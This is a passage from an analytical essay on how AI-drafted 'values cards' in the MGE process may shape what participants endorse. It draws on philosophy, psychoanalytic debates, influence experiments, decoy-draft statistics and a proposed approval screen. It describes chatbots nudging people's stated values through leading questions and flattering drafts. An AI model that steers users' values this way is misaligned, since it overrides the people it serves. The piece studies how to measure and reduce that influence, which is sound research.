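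The test also gives sensible results for people who take their values from a tradition. Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous only if they form their desires free of constraint by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular theory approves of. Under that requirement, the Christian woman in the abortion interview might not have values of her own, since she gets them from the Bible. By Christman's test they are hers, because she knows where they came from and is glad of it. She was less able to judge the line about "feelings of loyalty and blessing", because nothing in the transcript showed her where it came from.

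But people may pass this test too easily. In the autocomplete experiments, telling writers afterwards that the assistant was biased did not undo the shift in their opinions. A person may feel no alienation because the value suits them, or because the influence worked so well that the value now feels natural. Christman can reply that in the second case the influence distorted the person's reflection. But then somebody has to decide whether it did, which is close to the original problem. Even so, a yes from the teacher after she has heard about the other card would mean more than a yes from someone who doesn't know there could have been one.

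### Learning what one values from others

People learn what they care about from parents, friends, books and therapists, so if outside suggestions disqualified a value, hardly anyone would have values of their own. For example, a friend might remark that you always make sure the new person at work has company for lunch. If you then realise that this matters to you and that you'd like to do it more, most people wouldn't say that the value belongs to your friend.

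Some people may even need such help to live by their own values. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the philosopher Joel Anderson's comparison with disability. Just as a wheelchair user relies on ramps to get around a building, people can depend on "scaffolding", including technology, to run their own lives. A chatbot that helps an inarticulate person find words could be such scaffolding.

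The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of MGE participants said the process clarified their thinking, and that Republicans said so more than Democrats. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They are in a good position to know whether they felt clearer afterwards, and feeling clearer has some value even if no one ever trains a model on their cards.

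Still, the friend who noticed those lunches has watched you for a long time, while the chatbot has only what you typed in the last few minutes. You probably have other friends who see you differently, and you can take months to decide whether any of them is right. Readers of a novel are free to dislike its hero, and nobody asks them to endorse anything at the end. In MGE the teacher hears from one interviewer, sees one card, and approves it in the same session. Most of these differences come from the design of the process, so a hurried human interviewer with a single draft would cause much the same trouble.

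A person's suggestion isn't always better than a model's. Friends have their own reasons for wanting you to be a certain kind of person, and it can be awkward to tell them they're wrong about you.

### When a patient agrees with the analyst

Feeling clearer doesn't show that the card was right. Psychoanalysts spent much of the twentieth century arguing about a very similar inference. An analyst might tell a patient that his fear of horses hides a fear of his father. The patient thinks about it, agrees, and feels better. He may agree because the interpretation is true, or because he has learned from the analyst what to think.

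Sigmund Freud took this objection seriously. In a lecture published in 1917 he replied that an interpretation can only help a patient overcome his conflicts if it tallies with something real in him, and that the analyst's wrong guesses drop out along the way. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named this the Tally Argument in a 1984 book on the foundations of psychoanalysis, and reconstructed it from two premises:

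- Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
- Patients need that insight for a lasting cure.

If both premises are true, a lasting cure is evidence that the analyst's interpretations were correct. Grünbaum argued that the evidence doesn't support these premises. Neuroses sometimes clear up without treatment, and therapies that offer no Freudian insight seem to work about as well. Without the Tally Argument, he thought, analysts can't rule out that their patients' agreement, and even their memories and free associations, are products of suggestion. He concluded that what patients say in analysis can't confirm an interpretation, though he didn't claim that every interpretation was false. Researchers would need controlled studies outside the consulting room.

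Arguing from the 71% that the cards are accurate would follow the same reasoning, with clarity in place of the cure. The argument works only if a wrong card would have left people confused. But an attentive conversation could make people feel clearer whatever card it produced, and a good phrase can replace a muddled thought whether or not it fits the person's value. To test whether clarity depends on accuracy, researchers would have to vary the drafts that people see.

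Freud himself wrote in a 1937 paper that a patient's agreement has little value unless something follows from it, such as new memories that complete the analyst's account. Similarly, if the fairness card prompts the swimming teacher to describe how she once made her own nephew retake the test, her story is better evidence that she holds the value than "yes, exactly" is. Grünbaum would answer that suggestion can produce memories too, as it did in the students who remembered Loftus's non-existent barn. The story about the nephew is stronger evidence if other people were there who could confirm it.

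The philosophers Jim Hopkins and Thomas Nagel defended psychoanalysis differently. They pointed out that in everyday life we explain what people do by finding motives that make sense of it, and we rarely need a controlled experiment. We can trust an interpretation in the same way if it explains many details that the analyst couldn't have planted. This is a fair reply when there are many such details, as there may be when an analyst sees a patient several times a week for years. But the chatbot has only a few short messages, some of which answer its own leading questions.

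The psychoanalyst Donald Spence argued in 1982 that analysts should claim less. A coherent story about a patient's past may help the patient even if nobody can establish that things happened that way. Someone who thinks values are constructed could likewise say that a card may help a person even if nobody can establish that they already held the value it describes.

Jürgen Habermas gave patients the most authority, arguing that an interpretation is confirmed only when they recognise themselves in it and take up their own story again. Grünbaum objected that patients have no special authority on what caused their symptoms. That seems right about a fear of horses, whose cause is a fact about the past. Values are partly different, because valuing something partly means being willing to stand by it, and the swimming teacher has more say over that than anyone else. Habermas's argument is therefore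 stronger for values than for neuroses. But whether the teacher already cared about fairness when she sat down at the computer is a fact about the past, so Grünbaum's objection applies in full to that question.

When a person approves a value statement that a model worded, her approval can reasonably decide whether the statement is recorded as hers. But it doesn't show what she valued before she read the suggestion. In the same way, a ballot counts even if a leaflet changed the voter's mind, though it isn't evidence of what she thought before reading the leaflet.

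## How can one measure how much of an endorsement the draft produced?

Researchers can measure a draft's influence by changing the draft and seeing whether the approvals change. MGE's participants each saw one card, so the study's approval rates don't measure how many would have approved a different card just as readily.

### What MGE's figures show

The highest figure is the 97% of participants who reached a values card. This shows that the chatbot could nearly always produce a card, whatever the participant thought of it. The 97% presumably includes the Christian woman in the abortion interview, although the chatbot never resolved her objection to her card.

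In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the values they had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as agreement. The question covers both the participant's own card and the cards by other people that they voted for, so someone who was lukewarm about their own card but liked the others could honestly answer 4.

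Another 89% figure comes from the moral graph, where participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. It is the share who thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because people can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the one judged wiser. Neither version shows that the card fitted its owner.

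The Meaning Alignment Institute gives no figure for its claim that people endorse the cards even more than their own first answers. A figure would be hard to interpret, since people can prefer a text because it is better written. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the model's paragraph to their own about four times as often as the reverse, although it tended to exaggerate their views.

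None of these figures has a comparison group that saw a different draft. The closest comparison is with two groups that voted on short comments on a website called Polis. One group suggested rules for a chatbot in general. The other discussed the abortion question, starting from 25 opening messages that MGE participants had typed before the chatbot asked them anything further. MGE scored higher, but the Polis groups had no interview, no card and no stories about people becoming wiser, and any of these differences could explain the higher scores. To isolate the effect of the drafting, a study would need to give two groups the same interview and then show each group a different card.

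Asking participants whether the draft had influenced them wouldn't help much. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had both user reviews and AI summaries. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

### Random assignment to different drafts

Suppose everyone has the same interview about the abortion question. The software then writes two cards for each participant, one that puts the girl's autonomy first and one that puts guidance from people she trusts first, and shows the participant one of them at random. Both cards must be reasonable readings of the interview, so the researchers can have other people check the pairs and drop any in which one card contradicts what the participant said. Participants edit the card as usual, and the researchers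 count how many end up with a statement that puts autonomy first.

The numbers here are invented. Of 500 people who saw the autonomy card, 310 (62%) end with a statement that puts autonomy first. Of 500 who saw the guidance card, 240 (48%) do. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 20 points. Each person saw a randomly assigned card, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and the draft is by far the most likely cause of the difference. With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about 0 to 28 points, which is too wide to be much use.

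The result also gives an estimate of how many endorsements depended on the draft. If nobody reacts against a draft by choosing the opposite, then 48% of people would put autonomy first whichever card they saw, 38% wouldn't with either card, and the remaining 14% would follow the card they got. So about 70 of the 310 people who endorsed autonomy in the first group, or 23%, would have chosen something else if they had seen the other card. The 14% is a minimum, because if some people do react against drafts, more people must follow them to produce the same difference.

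The experiment can't identify those 70 people. It also can't show whether they changed their minds or just said yes, because a suggestion effect and an endorsement effect would both change the count. Asking everyone the abortion question again some days later, with no draft in front of them, would help separate the two effects.

Comparing two groups also doesn't show which result is closer to what people would have said unaided. For that, the researchers need a third group that has the interview but writes its own statements. If 50% of that group put autonomy first, the autonomy card would have added 12 points and the guidance card would have taken away only 2. A fourth group could see the model's ordinary draft, written with no instruction to favour either value. Comparing the fourth group with the third would give an estimate of the model lean.

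Similar experiments have worked with other kinds of text. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated topics, with an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or none. People's attitudes moved towards the summary they saw. In the experiment that Bhat and colleagues reanalysed, people whose assistant either praised or criticised social media wrote about a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. This effect would not show up in a comparison of only the two assistants, so the group without AI is needed.

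Varying only the card also misses any influence the chatbot had earlier in the conversation. If its questions had already led the father to talk about curiosity, both of his cards would be based on that conversation. Researchers could also vary the questions, assigning a quarter of participants to each combination of questions and card. If the questions mattered more than the card, a better approval step would fix only a small part of the problem.

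### Drafts that shouldn't fit

A decoy draft is designed not to fit the person. The father might see a card from a stranger's interview that has little in common with anything he said. If he approves it, his approval of his real card is only weak evidence that it fits him.

The share of people who accept decoys can be used to correct an approval rate. Suppose a share *d* of participants accept any draft, and the rest accept a draft only if it fits. Let *f* be the share of drafts that fit, and assume it is the same for both kinds of people. Everyone in the first group approves, and so does a share *f* of the others. The approval rate *E* is therefore

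*E* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*.

Subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

*f* = (*E* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

Examiners use the same reasoning to correct multiple-choice scores for guessing.

In the MGE study, 95% of participants felt that a card substituted for their own represented them well (*E* = 0.95). Nobody measured *d* in that study, so the table shows what the 95% would mean for different values of *d*.

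| Share who accept any draft (*d*) | Share of drafts that fit (*f*) | People in 100 who approve a draft that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 45 |

When *d* is 0.80, for example, 80 people in 100 approve whatever they see. Of the 20 who are selective, 15 approve, which makes 95 approvals. Only the responses of the selective 20 are evidence about fit, so the estimate of fit is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

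The correction matters most when *d* is high, but it is also least precise then, because it depends on a few selective people. With 500 ordinary drafts and 100 decoys, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would run from about 0.88 to 0.95 for a measured *d* of 0.40, and from about 0.61 to 0.89 for one of 0.80.

The formula can also go wrong in several ways, not all in the same direction.

**Some decoys fit by accident.** People hold more than one value, so the father might sincerely approve a stranger's card about discipline. Ignoring these accidental fits makes the real drafts look worse than they are. If 80% of participants accept their decoy but half of the decoys happen to fit, the same reasoning gives a true *d* of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and *f* rises from 0.75 to about 0.88.

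**Real errors are smaller than the errors in decoys.** A faulty card usually has only one or two wrong lines, and people may let those pass even if they would reject a stranger's card. If they accept 40% of decoys but 90% of real cards with a mistake, the formula with *d* = 0.40 gives an estimate that 92% of drafts fit when only 50% do. This may be the most serious weakness, because it makes a project look better than it is.

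**Decoys may be less flattering than the real cards.** According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people judged made-up AI predictions about themselves to be more valid when the predictions were positive. Someone may reject a decoy because it is unflattering, which would make *d* too low. Researchers should match decoys to the real cards in tone, length and amount of detail.

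Selective people may reject a card that fits because they dislike a phrase in it or want to improve the card. The formula counts every such rejection as a misfit, so *f* comes out too low.

Even a perfect decoy test would mainly detect the endorsement effect. If the father comes to care about curiosity while reading his card, he accepts the card because it now fits him, and the formula counts it as a good draft.

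### Which decoy to use

A card from a stranger's interview is one option, and each alternative detects something a little different.

A test with a reversed draft, which states the opposite of what the person said, can detect people who approve without reading. But a low acceptance rate would be only weak evidence that people notice real errors, because most of those are much subtler.

A generic draft is a card that the model writes from the question without seeing the interview. If parents approved the generic homework card as often as their own, their approvals wouldn't show that the interview had captured anything personal. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) made a similar comparison for communication style in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*. A model built profiles of 20 employees from records of their communication at work, then wrote replies to imagined workplace situations. The employees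 ranked these replies against generic ones without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the replies based on their profiles, though this varied a lot between people and situations. The participants could therefore tell personal replies from generic ones, at least when they saw both together.

MGE's software already measures how similar two cards are, so researchers could also show people cards with varying degrees of similarity to their own and record how approval changes. They then wouldn't have to decide in advance which cards don't fit. Participants are reading selectively if approval falls steeply as the cards become less similar, and probably aren't if it hardly falls.

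In the closest existing test on values, Yun and colleagues showed participants random portraits. The test can't supply *d*, because participants rated how much each portrait was like them and didn't accept or reject it.

Decoys require some deception. After the experiment with swapped chatbot replies, Wu gave everyone a written explanation, and nobody asked to withdraw their data. A values project would also have to keep approved decoys out of the moral graph and show participants their real card before they leave. Otherwise some would go home thinking a stranger's values were their own.

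### What the person wrote first

Before the interview, the father could write down, without help, what he thinks matters when a boy won't do his homework. Researchers could then compare his statement with the card. If he writes only about keeping promises and the card is about curiosity, they know that something changed in between, but not whether the interview clarified his view or replaced it. If he writes only a slogan, they will have little to compare.

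They could make the comparison fairer by asking him for three things he would pay attention to, since a card consists of such a list. Other people could then read his list and try to pick out his card from five cards about homework, which they would get right 20% of the time by guessing. If they did no better than that across many participants, the cards would have kept hardly anything that people had written by themselves. If they did much better, the cards would have kept something personal, though perhaps with additions.

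Writing first may also change the interview, since people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. That would make the drafting look safer than it normally is. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of participants to write first, then comparing the two halves' cards.

Researchers also need to store the first statement where the participant can't revise it. In Shang and colleagues' study, employees rated their own communication style before they saw the model's ratings next to theirs, with quotations as evidence. The comparison led them to revise their self-ratings. They may have been right to, because the quotations could remind them of things they had forgotten. But a researcher who compared the model's ratings only with the revised ones would have found more agreement than there was at first.

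### Two interviewers for one person

If two chatbots interview the father separately and both arrive at curiosity, the card probably depends less on one chatbot's choice of questions. If one arrives at curiosity and the other at keeping promises, and he approves both, his approvals are better evidence of what he can accept than of what he values most.

The rate of agreement needs a baseline, since many parents would get similar cards anyway. If the two interviewers produce matching cards for 60% of parents, that is impressive when cards from two different parents match 10% of the time, but much less so when they match 50% of the time.

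The second interview isn't fully independent, because the father may repeat phrases he picked up in the first. Half of the participants should meet the interviewers in the opposite order, and the two interviews should ideally be some days apart. Having two models draft cards from the same transcript takes less work, but it measures only the effect of the drafting, not the effect of the interview questions.

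Two models can also agree because they share a lean. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three companies, and on nearly every measure all three changed readers' impressions in the same direction. The average changes were 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points out of 100. So one of the two interviewers should preferably be a person. A much longer AI interview may not be a good standard of comparison, since *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found that an hour-long one did not improve predictions of people's decisions.

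### A second look later

MGE participants approve their cards within minutes of the conversation, and there is now some evidence that this is a bad time to ask. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they answered a different third of the values questionnaire that Yun and colleagues had used.

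Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three quarters of participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the dilemma's considerations. The models' instructions were to help people reason without recommending anything, and they named no values. Most experiments on AI influence instead steer the models to one side.

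Participants who talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than participants who read the fixed text did. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference was close to zero. Participants' ratings of the model did not predict how far their answers shifted, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect.

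This is the most direct evidence so far that an ordinary chatbot conversation can affect what people say they value. However, participants did not approve a draft. The questionnaire also measures broad priorities, while a card lists what someone attends to in one kind of situation. It is unclear why the effect faded, since the median session lasted only 29 minutes and the last measurement followed a new dilemma, which may have brought other values to mind.

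For a values card, the second look should therefore concern the same question, perhaps a week later. Some people will have changed their minds for ordinary reasons, so a group that wrote its own statements should get a second look too. If 90% of that group still endorse their statements after a week but only 75% of the people given cards still endorse theirs, the 15-point difference is a rough estimate of the share of card approvals that depended on the circumstances in which people gave them.

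An endorsement that lasts is harder to interpret. The father may stand by the card because it was right, because he remembers approving it, or because the interview permanently changed him. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, much of the chatbot's influence on moral judgements remained two weeks later.

### Changing how strongly the chatbot asks for a yes

Researchers can also keep the card the same and vary the request. They might tell some participants that most people are happy with their card, and tell others that many cards contain a mistake and ask for help finding it. If 95% approve after the first message and 80% after the second, at least 15% of people give an answer that depends on the request. Neither figure shows how many would approve without pressure, because asking people to find mistakes also pressures them, and some will object to a good card just to oblige.

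Adding decoys helps to distinguish sincere objections from those made to please. If the second message makes people reject more decoys but hardly any more real cards, it has made them more careful. If the message increases rejections of both equally, it has probably just made people more likely to reject any card.

The combination also tests the correction formula. Suppose that with the friendly message 95% accept their own card and 80% accept a decoy, which gives an *f* of 75%. With the critical message, only 50% accept a decoy. The cards haven't changed, so *f* should still be 75%, and approval of people's own cards should fall to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.75, or about 88%. If it falls only to 93%, the formula gives an *f* of 86%. The same cards can't fit both 75% and 86% of people, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

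### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different drafts of their own value statement, or included decoy drafts, and counted the approvals. Röttger and colleagues come closest, though they studied opinions instead of values. Their participants wrote a paragraph before seeing a model's version, and the researchers randomly assigned both the model and the material it wrote from.

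One of their follow-up experiments used a system that chose paragraphs closer to the writer's own position, which cut the exaggeration by about half. The share of cases in which writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own then fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, so about ten percentage points of that preference depended on features of the less faithful drafts. But the more faithful paragraphs also came across as less clear and less confident, so writers may have preferred the earlier drafts for their clarity rather than their exaggeration. Either way, the more faithful version was less popular, which is a good reason not to use approval as a measure of accuracy.

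*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of summaries of many people's opinions. In the study, 4,500 people each gave their own opinion on a question and then judged how well an AI-written summary of the public's views represented it. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Because each person's opinion is on record, researchers can see whose views a summary leaves out, which an overall approval rate would hide. A decoy here could be a summary with the person's position deliberately removed. If people felt almost as well represented by the decoy, their ratings would be weak evidence that the original summary included their views.

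Running such a test on values cards would be fairly cheap. The randomised experiment with two groups of 500 would need 1,000 people to do a 15-minute interview. At the roughly $12 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid, they would earn about $3,000 in total.

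## What reduces the influence of the draft?

A project that drafts value statements could change the interview, how the model writes the card, the approval screen or what happens afterwards. MGE's published results don't compare versions of any of these, so most evidence on possible remedies comes from other tasks.

### Writing first

Writing a statement before the interview can reduce the draft's influence as well as help measure it, because the father would have his own words to compare with the card. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he only turns to AI after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the "seed" of an idea is his.

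In an early experiment with a related approach, working unaided first did not protect people from an AI's bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a made-up disease from images of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave good advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells. In the third experiment, 99 people judged 40 images alone and then 40 with the advice. Their errors on the misleading images rose from 7% to 37% when the advice began, although Vicente and Matute had expected the unaided work to protect them. The error rate was also 37% among people who had the advice from the start.

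Those participants had practised the task, but each image was new, so they had no earlier answer of their own to compare with the advice. The father, by contrast, would already have answered the same question.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested something closer to this. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health, such as the risks of daytime sleepiness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others first had to come up with at least three ideas alone. Those who started alone had ideas that overlapped less with the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on the researchers' measure) and felt more ownership of the result (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). The study's design partly explains the lower overlap, because these people had written at least three ideas before they saw any of the model's. The result doesn't show that they resisted the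 suggestions that came later.

Writing first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote the best essays if they worked alone before getting access to a model. When time was short, people who had the model from the start did best. An MGE session lasts about 15 minutes, so people asked to write first without extra time could end up writing a hurried slogan.

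People may not stand by their first statement even when they wrote it carefully. The participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues had already written a full paragraph, and most still preferred the model's. But the model changed readers' impressions only about half as much when it worked from that paragraph instead of a rating. The researchers should therefore give the father's statement to the model that writes his card, as well as keep it in their records.

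### Showing people what the model favours

Warning people that a model is biased has mostly failed to reduce its influence in co-writing experiments, but more specific information may work better. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts on topics such as their favourite food or festival. All of them got autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

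Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. The charts showed, for example, that the AI rated family as very important and politics as not at all important. Nobody saw the charts while writing. The researchers then measured reliance, the share of the finished text that came from the model.

| What people saw before writing | Share of text from the model |
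|---|---|
| No overview | 36% |
| The AI's values | 24% |
| The AI's values, after answering the same questions themselves | 30% |
| The AI's values beside their own answers | 32% |

Gao and colleagues report an average reduction of 20%, but only the fall from 36% to 24% was statistically significant. That result is less certain than it looks because the test seems to have treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them. A comparison of all four groups at once found no statistically significant differences in reliance.

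People who saw only the AI's values also wrote texts that were less alike, and they more often added personal details, such as the story of a cornbread recipe. The other two groups that saw an overview wrote texts that were more alike than those of people who saw nothing. It is unclear why thinking about one's own values would weaken the effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that a comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, and so easier to trust. If they are right, asking the father to write his own statement first could make an overview less useful.

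The study did not measure whether the overview protected people's opinions. In the autocomplete experiments, people who accepted none of the model's words still shifted towards its position, so using less of a model's text doesn't mean being less influenced by it. The failure of the warnings may therefore not conflict with the partial success of the overview, since the two targeted different outcomes. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so the overview probably made people keener to use their own words in general and did less to help them spot biased suggestions.

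For MGE, an overview would have to describe the drafts. For example, it might show parents that the model mentions curiosity on twice as many cards as parents do when they write alone. Researchers would first have to measure any such difference, and nobody has shown that knowing about it would change which cards people approve.

### Asking without answering

During the interview, the chatbot can ask "What did you notice that evening?" instead of "Did you notice how interested he was?" An open question leaves the father to supply the content, but it's harder to answer, so skilled interviewers follow up a vague reply by asking for an example.

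Banning encouragement would probably go too far. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between praising a person's contribution and endorsing what the person said. Their AI interviewer did both in one turn. It told a student "Those are great examples", which encourages more examples, and then asserted that AI could definitely speed up learning. The chatbot could thank the father for describing the evening in such detail without telling him that curiosity is a wonderful thing to care about.

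The chatbot can still summarize what a person says if it keeps to their words. "You said he draws the castle before he builds it" leaves the father little to correct, while "You value nurturing creativity" states a conclusion he hasn't reached. The chatbot should also ask whether it has understood him before it bases another question on the summary.

Instructions alone may not be enough, since the interviewer that Zhang and colleagues studied often did not follow an instruction to ask one question at a time. They suggest, but did not test, having a second process check each question before the participant receives it. It could also reject questions that presuppose an answer. This check would delay each reply, which matters less in a typed interview than in a spoken one.

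### Linking each line to what the person said

A model can write a card mostly from quotations, so that its list includes "He draws the whole castle before he starts" instead of "signs of creative engagement". This keeps details that a summary would lose, but when other participants vote, the card may get fewer votes than one with more polished phrases. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs persuaded other readers better than the writer's own only when the model had greatly changed the impression the paragraph gave.

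The model could also supply less of the text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people each did two writing tasks, and they took more from the AI when it gave a complete answer than when it gave a partial suggestion. But the AI gave complete answers only in the analytical task and partial suggestions only in the creative one, so the type of task may explain the difference. A chatbot could give the father a list with three blank lines and a question beside each, though he may leave them blank.

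Whoever writes the lines, each one on the card can link to the passage it is based on, and a line with no passage can be marked as added by the model. The father could then see at once that he never mentioned eyes lighting up. The passage should include the chatbot's question, since people can repeat its phrases, as the woman in the abortion interview did with "the right path".

Simple software can confirm that a quotation appears in the transcript, but the person has to judge whether it supports the line. Even then, a well-chosen quotation could make a wrong line seem right. Similarly, the employees who saw quotations beside a model's ratings of their communication style revised their own ratings.

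### How often do interviewees correct a researcher?

Researchers who interview people have long faced a similar problem. Many send the transcript or their interpretation back to the interviewee and ask whether it is right, a practice called member checking. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba recommended it in 1985 as a way to make qualitative research more credible.

People seldom object to researchers' interpretations of what they said. In *Member checking* (2016), Birt, Scott and colleagues sent a four-page summary of their findings to 50 people with melanoma whom they had interviewed about seeking medical help. The cover letter said the results weren't final, and the summary had blank spaces for comments. Twenty-eight people returned it, and only a couple disagreed with anything. In *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, researchers sent older people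 a summary after each of three rounds of interviews. One participant felt misinterpreted once, and nobody else had any remarks.

Verbatim transcripts sometimes get more corrections. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) sent transcripts to 51 senior people in Canadian health care. Of the 22 who replied, 16 made changes. They reworded 204 passages, removed 39 statements and added 43. But in *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms*, 18 of 20 teachers and teacher educators returned their transcripts unchanged. The Canadians may have been more used to editing documents, and they had been speaking about a sensitive public policy.

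These numbers don't show how many mistakes there were to find, and interviewers who have talked with someone for an hour may usually understand them. But critics of member checking suspect it often becomes a formality. Birt and colleagues cite Sue Estroff, who suggested that patients may accept a researcher's account just as they accept a doctor's decisions. A review by Thomas found little evidence that member checks improve research findings, though they can help researchers get permission to quote people.

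In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a study of when hospital staff raise concerns, the researchers sent summaries of their interpretations to all 17 participants. Nobody asked for a change, but the researchers did not take this as agreement. MGE could be equally cautious about treating an unedited card as agreement.

How researchers ask also seems to matter. Birt and colleagues asked melanoma patients whether they agreed that people sometimes think a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor. One wrote "No" and explained that the rushed atmosphere at the doctor's office had put them off. A yes-or-no button would have recorded the disagreement but not the reason. Asking "What is wrong or missing?" before asking for approval makes correction part of the task, so the father doesn't have to feel difficult for offering one. But some people will invent a fault to be helpful,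 and those who struggle to find words will also struggle to answer this question.

### Offering more than one draft

Offering two drafts gives people something to compare, as the four portraits did in the study by Yun and colleagues. It also makes acquiescence less of a problem, because people can't choose between drafts just by saying yes. Survey experiments that tried multiple-choice questions found no evidence that they worked better, but those questions didn't include drafts to compare.

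The drafts should appear in random order. Suppose 20% of parents take whichever draft comes first, and 60% of the others prefer a draft about promises to one about curiosity. If the curiosity draft always comes first, the promises draft gets only 48% of the choices (0.8 × 0.6). With random order, it also gets half of the 20% who take the first draft, which brings it to 58%, much closer to 60%. Random order makes the totals more accurate but doesn't help the individual, since a parent who takes the first draft still gets one at random.

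The drafts also need to be equally well written, or the choice may only show which one reads better.

Two drafts by one model can favor the same values, and drafts by different companies' models often do too. Parents offered only "Igniting Curiosity" and "Nurturing Creativity" cannot choose discipline. The drafts should therefore differ on something that would affect a decision, and people should be able to answer "neither" or "both".

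### An approval screen for the father

Suppose the father wrote before the interview, "Homework first, then the computer. A deal is a deal." During the interview he talked about a broken promise and, after the chatbot asked about curiosity, about his son's drawings. He now sees two drafts in random order instead of one finished card. The drafts have no titles because a tired reader might look at nothing else.

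| Draft | Line | What it rests on | Mark on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether he does what he promised | "A deal is a deal" | Your words, before the interview |
| A | Whether I keep my side of the bargain | "I said we'd play afterwards, and we did" | Your idea, reworded |
| A | Whether he tells me when he can't keep a promise | Nothing | Added by the model |
| B | The drawings he makes before he builds a castle | "He draws the whole castle before he starts" | Your words, after a question about curiosity |
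| B | Whether the homework connects to something he likes | "He did the maths when it was about towers" | Your idea, reworded |
| B | Moments when his eyes light up with interest | Nothing | Added by the model |

The screen then takes him through five steps:

1. It shows him his first statement and asks what he told the chatbot that neither draft includes.
2. It asks which lines are wrong. He can strike out a line with one click or type over it.
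3. It asks about a case in which the drafts disagree. His son promised to stop playing at six, but at six he is absorbed in designing a tower. What matters most in deciding what to do? The father can choose the promise, the boy's absorption, something else, or "I don't know".
4. It asks him to choose draft A, draft B, lines from both, or neither.
5. It asks whether the statement holds only in some situations or for some people, and adds his answer to the card.

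The lines the model added are greyed out and stay off the card unless the father clicks to include them. On the present MGE card, a line he never mentioned stays if he does nothing. Requiring a click will lose some good lines, because a father who recognises himself in the one about eyes lighting up may not bother to click.

The tower case best distinguishes the two values, since almost any parent would approve both lists. If he chooses draft B but says that the promise matters most, the chatbot should ask him about the difference instead of choosing for him. The last step would have let the Christian woman state her condition that the card apply only to fellow Christians.

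The screen can't undo the effects of the earlier conversation. The father may talk about the drawings only because the chatbot asked about them, and he may now care about them more than he did before. The screen also takes longer. If it adds five minutes at $12 an hour, it costs a dollar per person, or $500 for a study the size of MGE. The bigger problem may be that some people get tired and leave, or click through all five steps as quickly as they would have clicked yes.

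### A second look

The father's approval could be provisional for a week, after which he could review the card and keep, change or withdraw it. By then, the immediate effect of the conversation may have faded, and he would have had a week of evenings with his son to compare with what the card says.

Many people won't come back to review their statements after a delay. Birt and colleagues heard from 56% of the people they wrote to, and Hagens and colleagues from 43%. At those rates, between 215 and 280 of MGE's 500 participants would respond, though paying them would probably help. Counting silence as approval would bring back the problem the delay was meant to solve, while dropping everyone who doesn't respond would favour people with time to spare.

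A changed answer also doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Koelsch (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview*, argues that researchers shouldn't expect people to stay the same between an interview and the check. The father may have learned something during the week. If he changes the card, the project should keep both versions and ask him why.

### How much help should people get?

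All of these remedies have the model do less or the person do more. With too little help, many people will stop at a statement like "A deal is a deal", which a developer can't use to train a chatbot. People who are good at describing what they pay attention to will then have more influence on the results. More help lets other people produce a usable statement, but more of it comes from the model.

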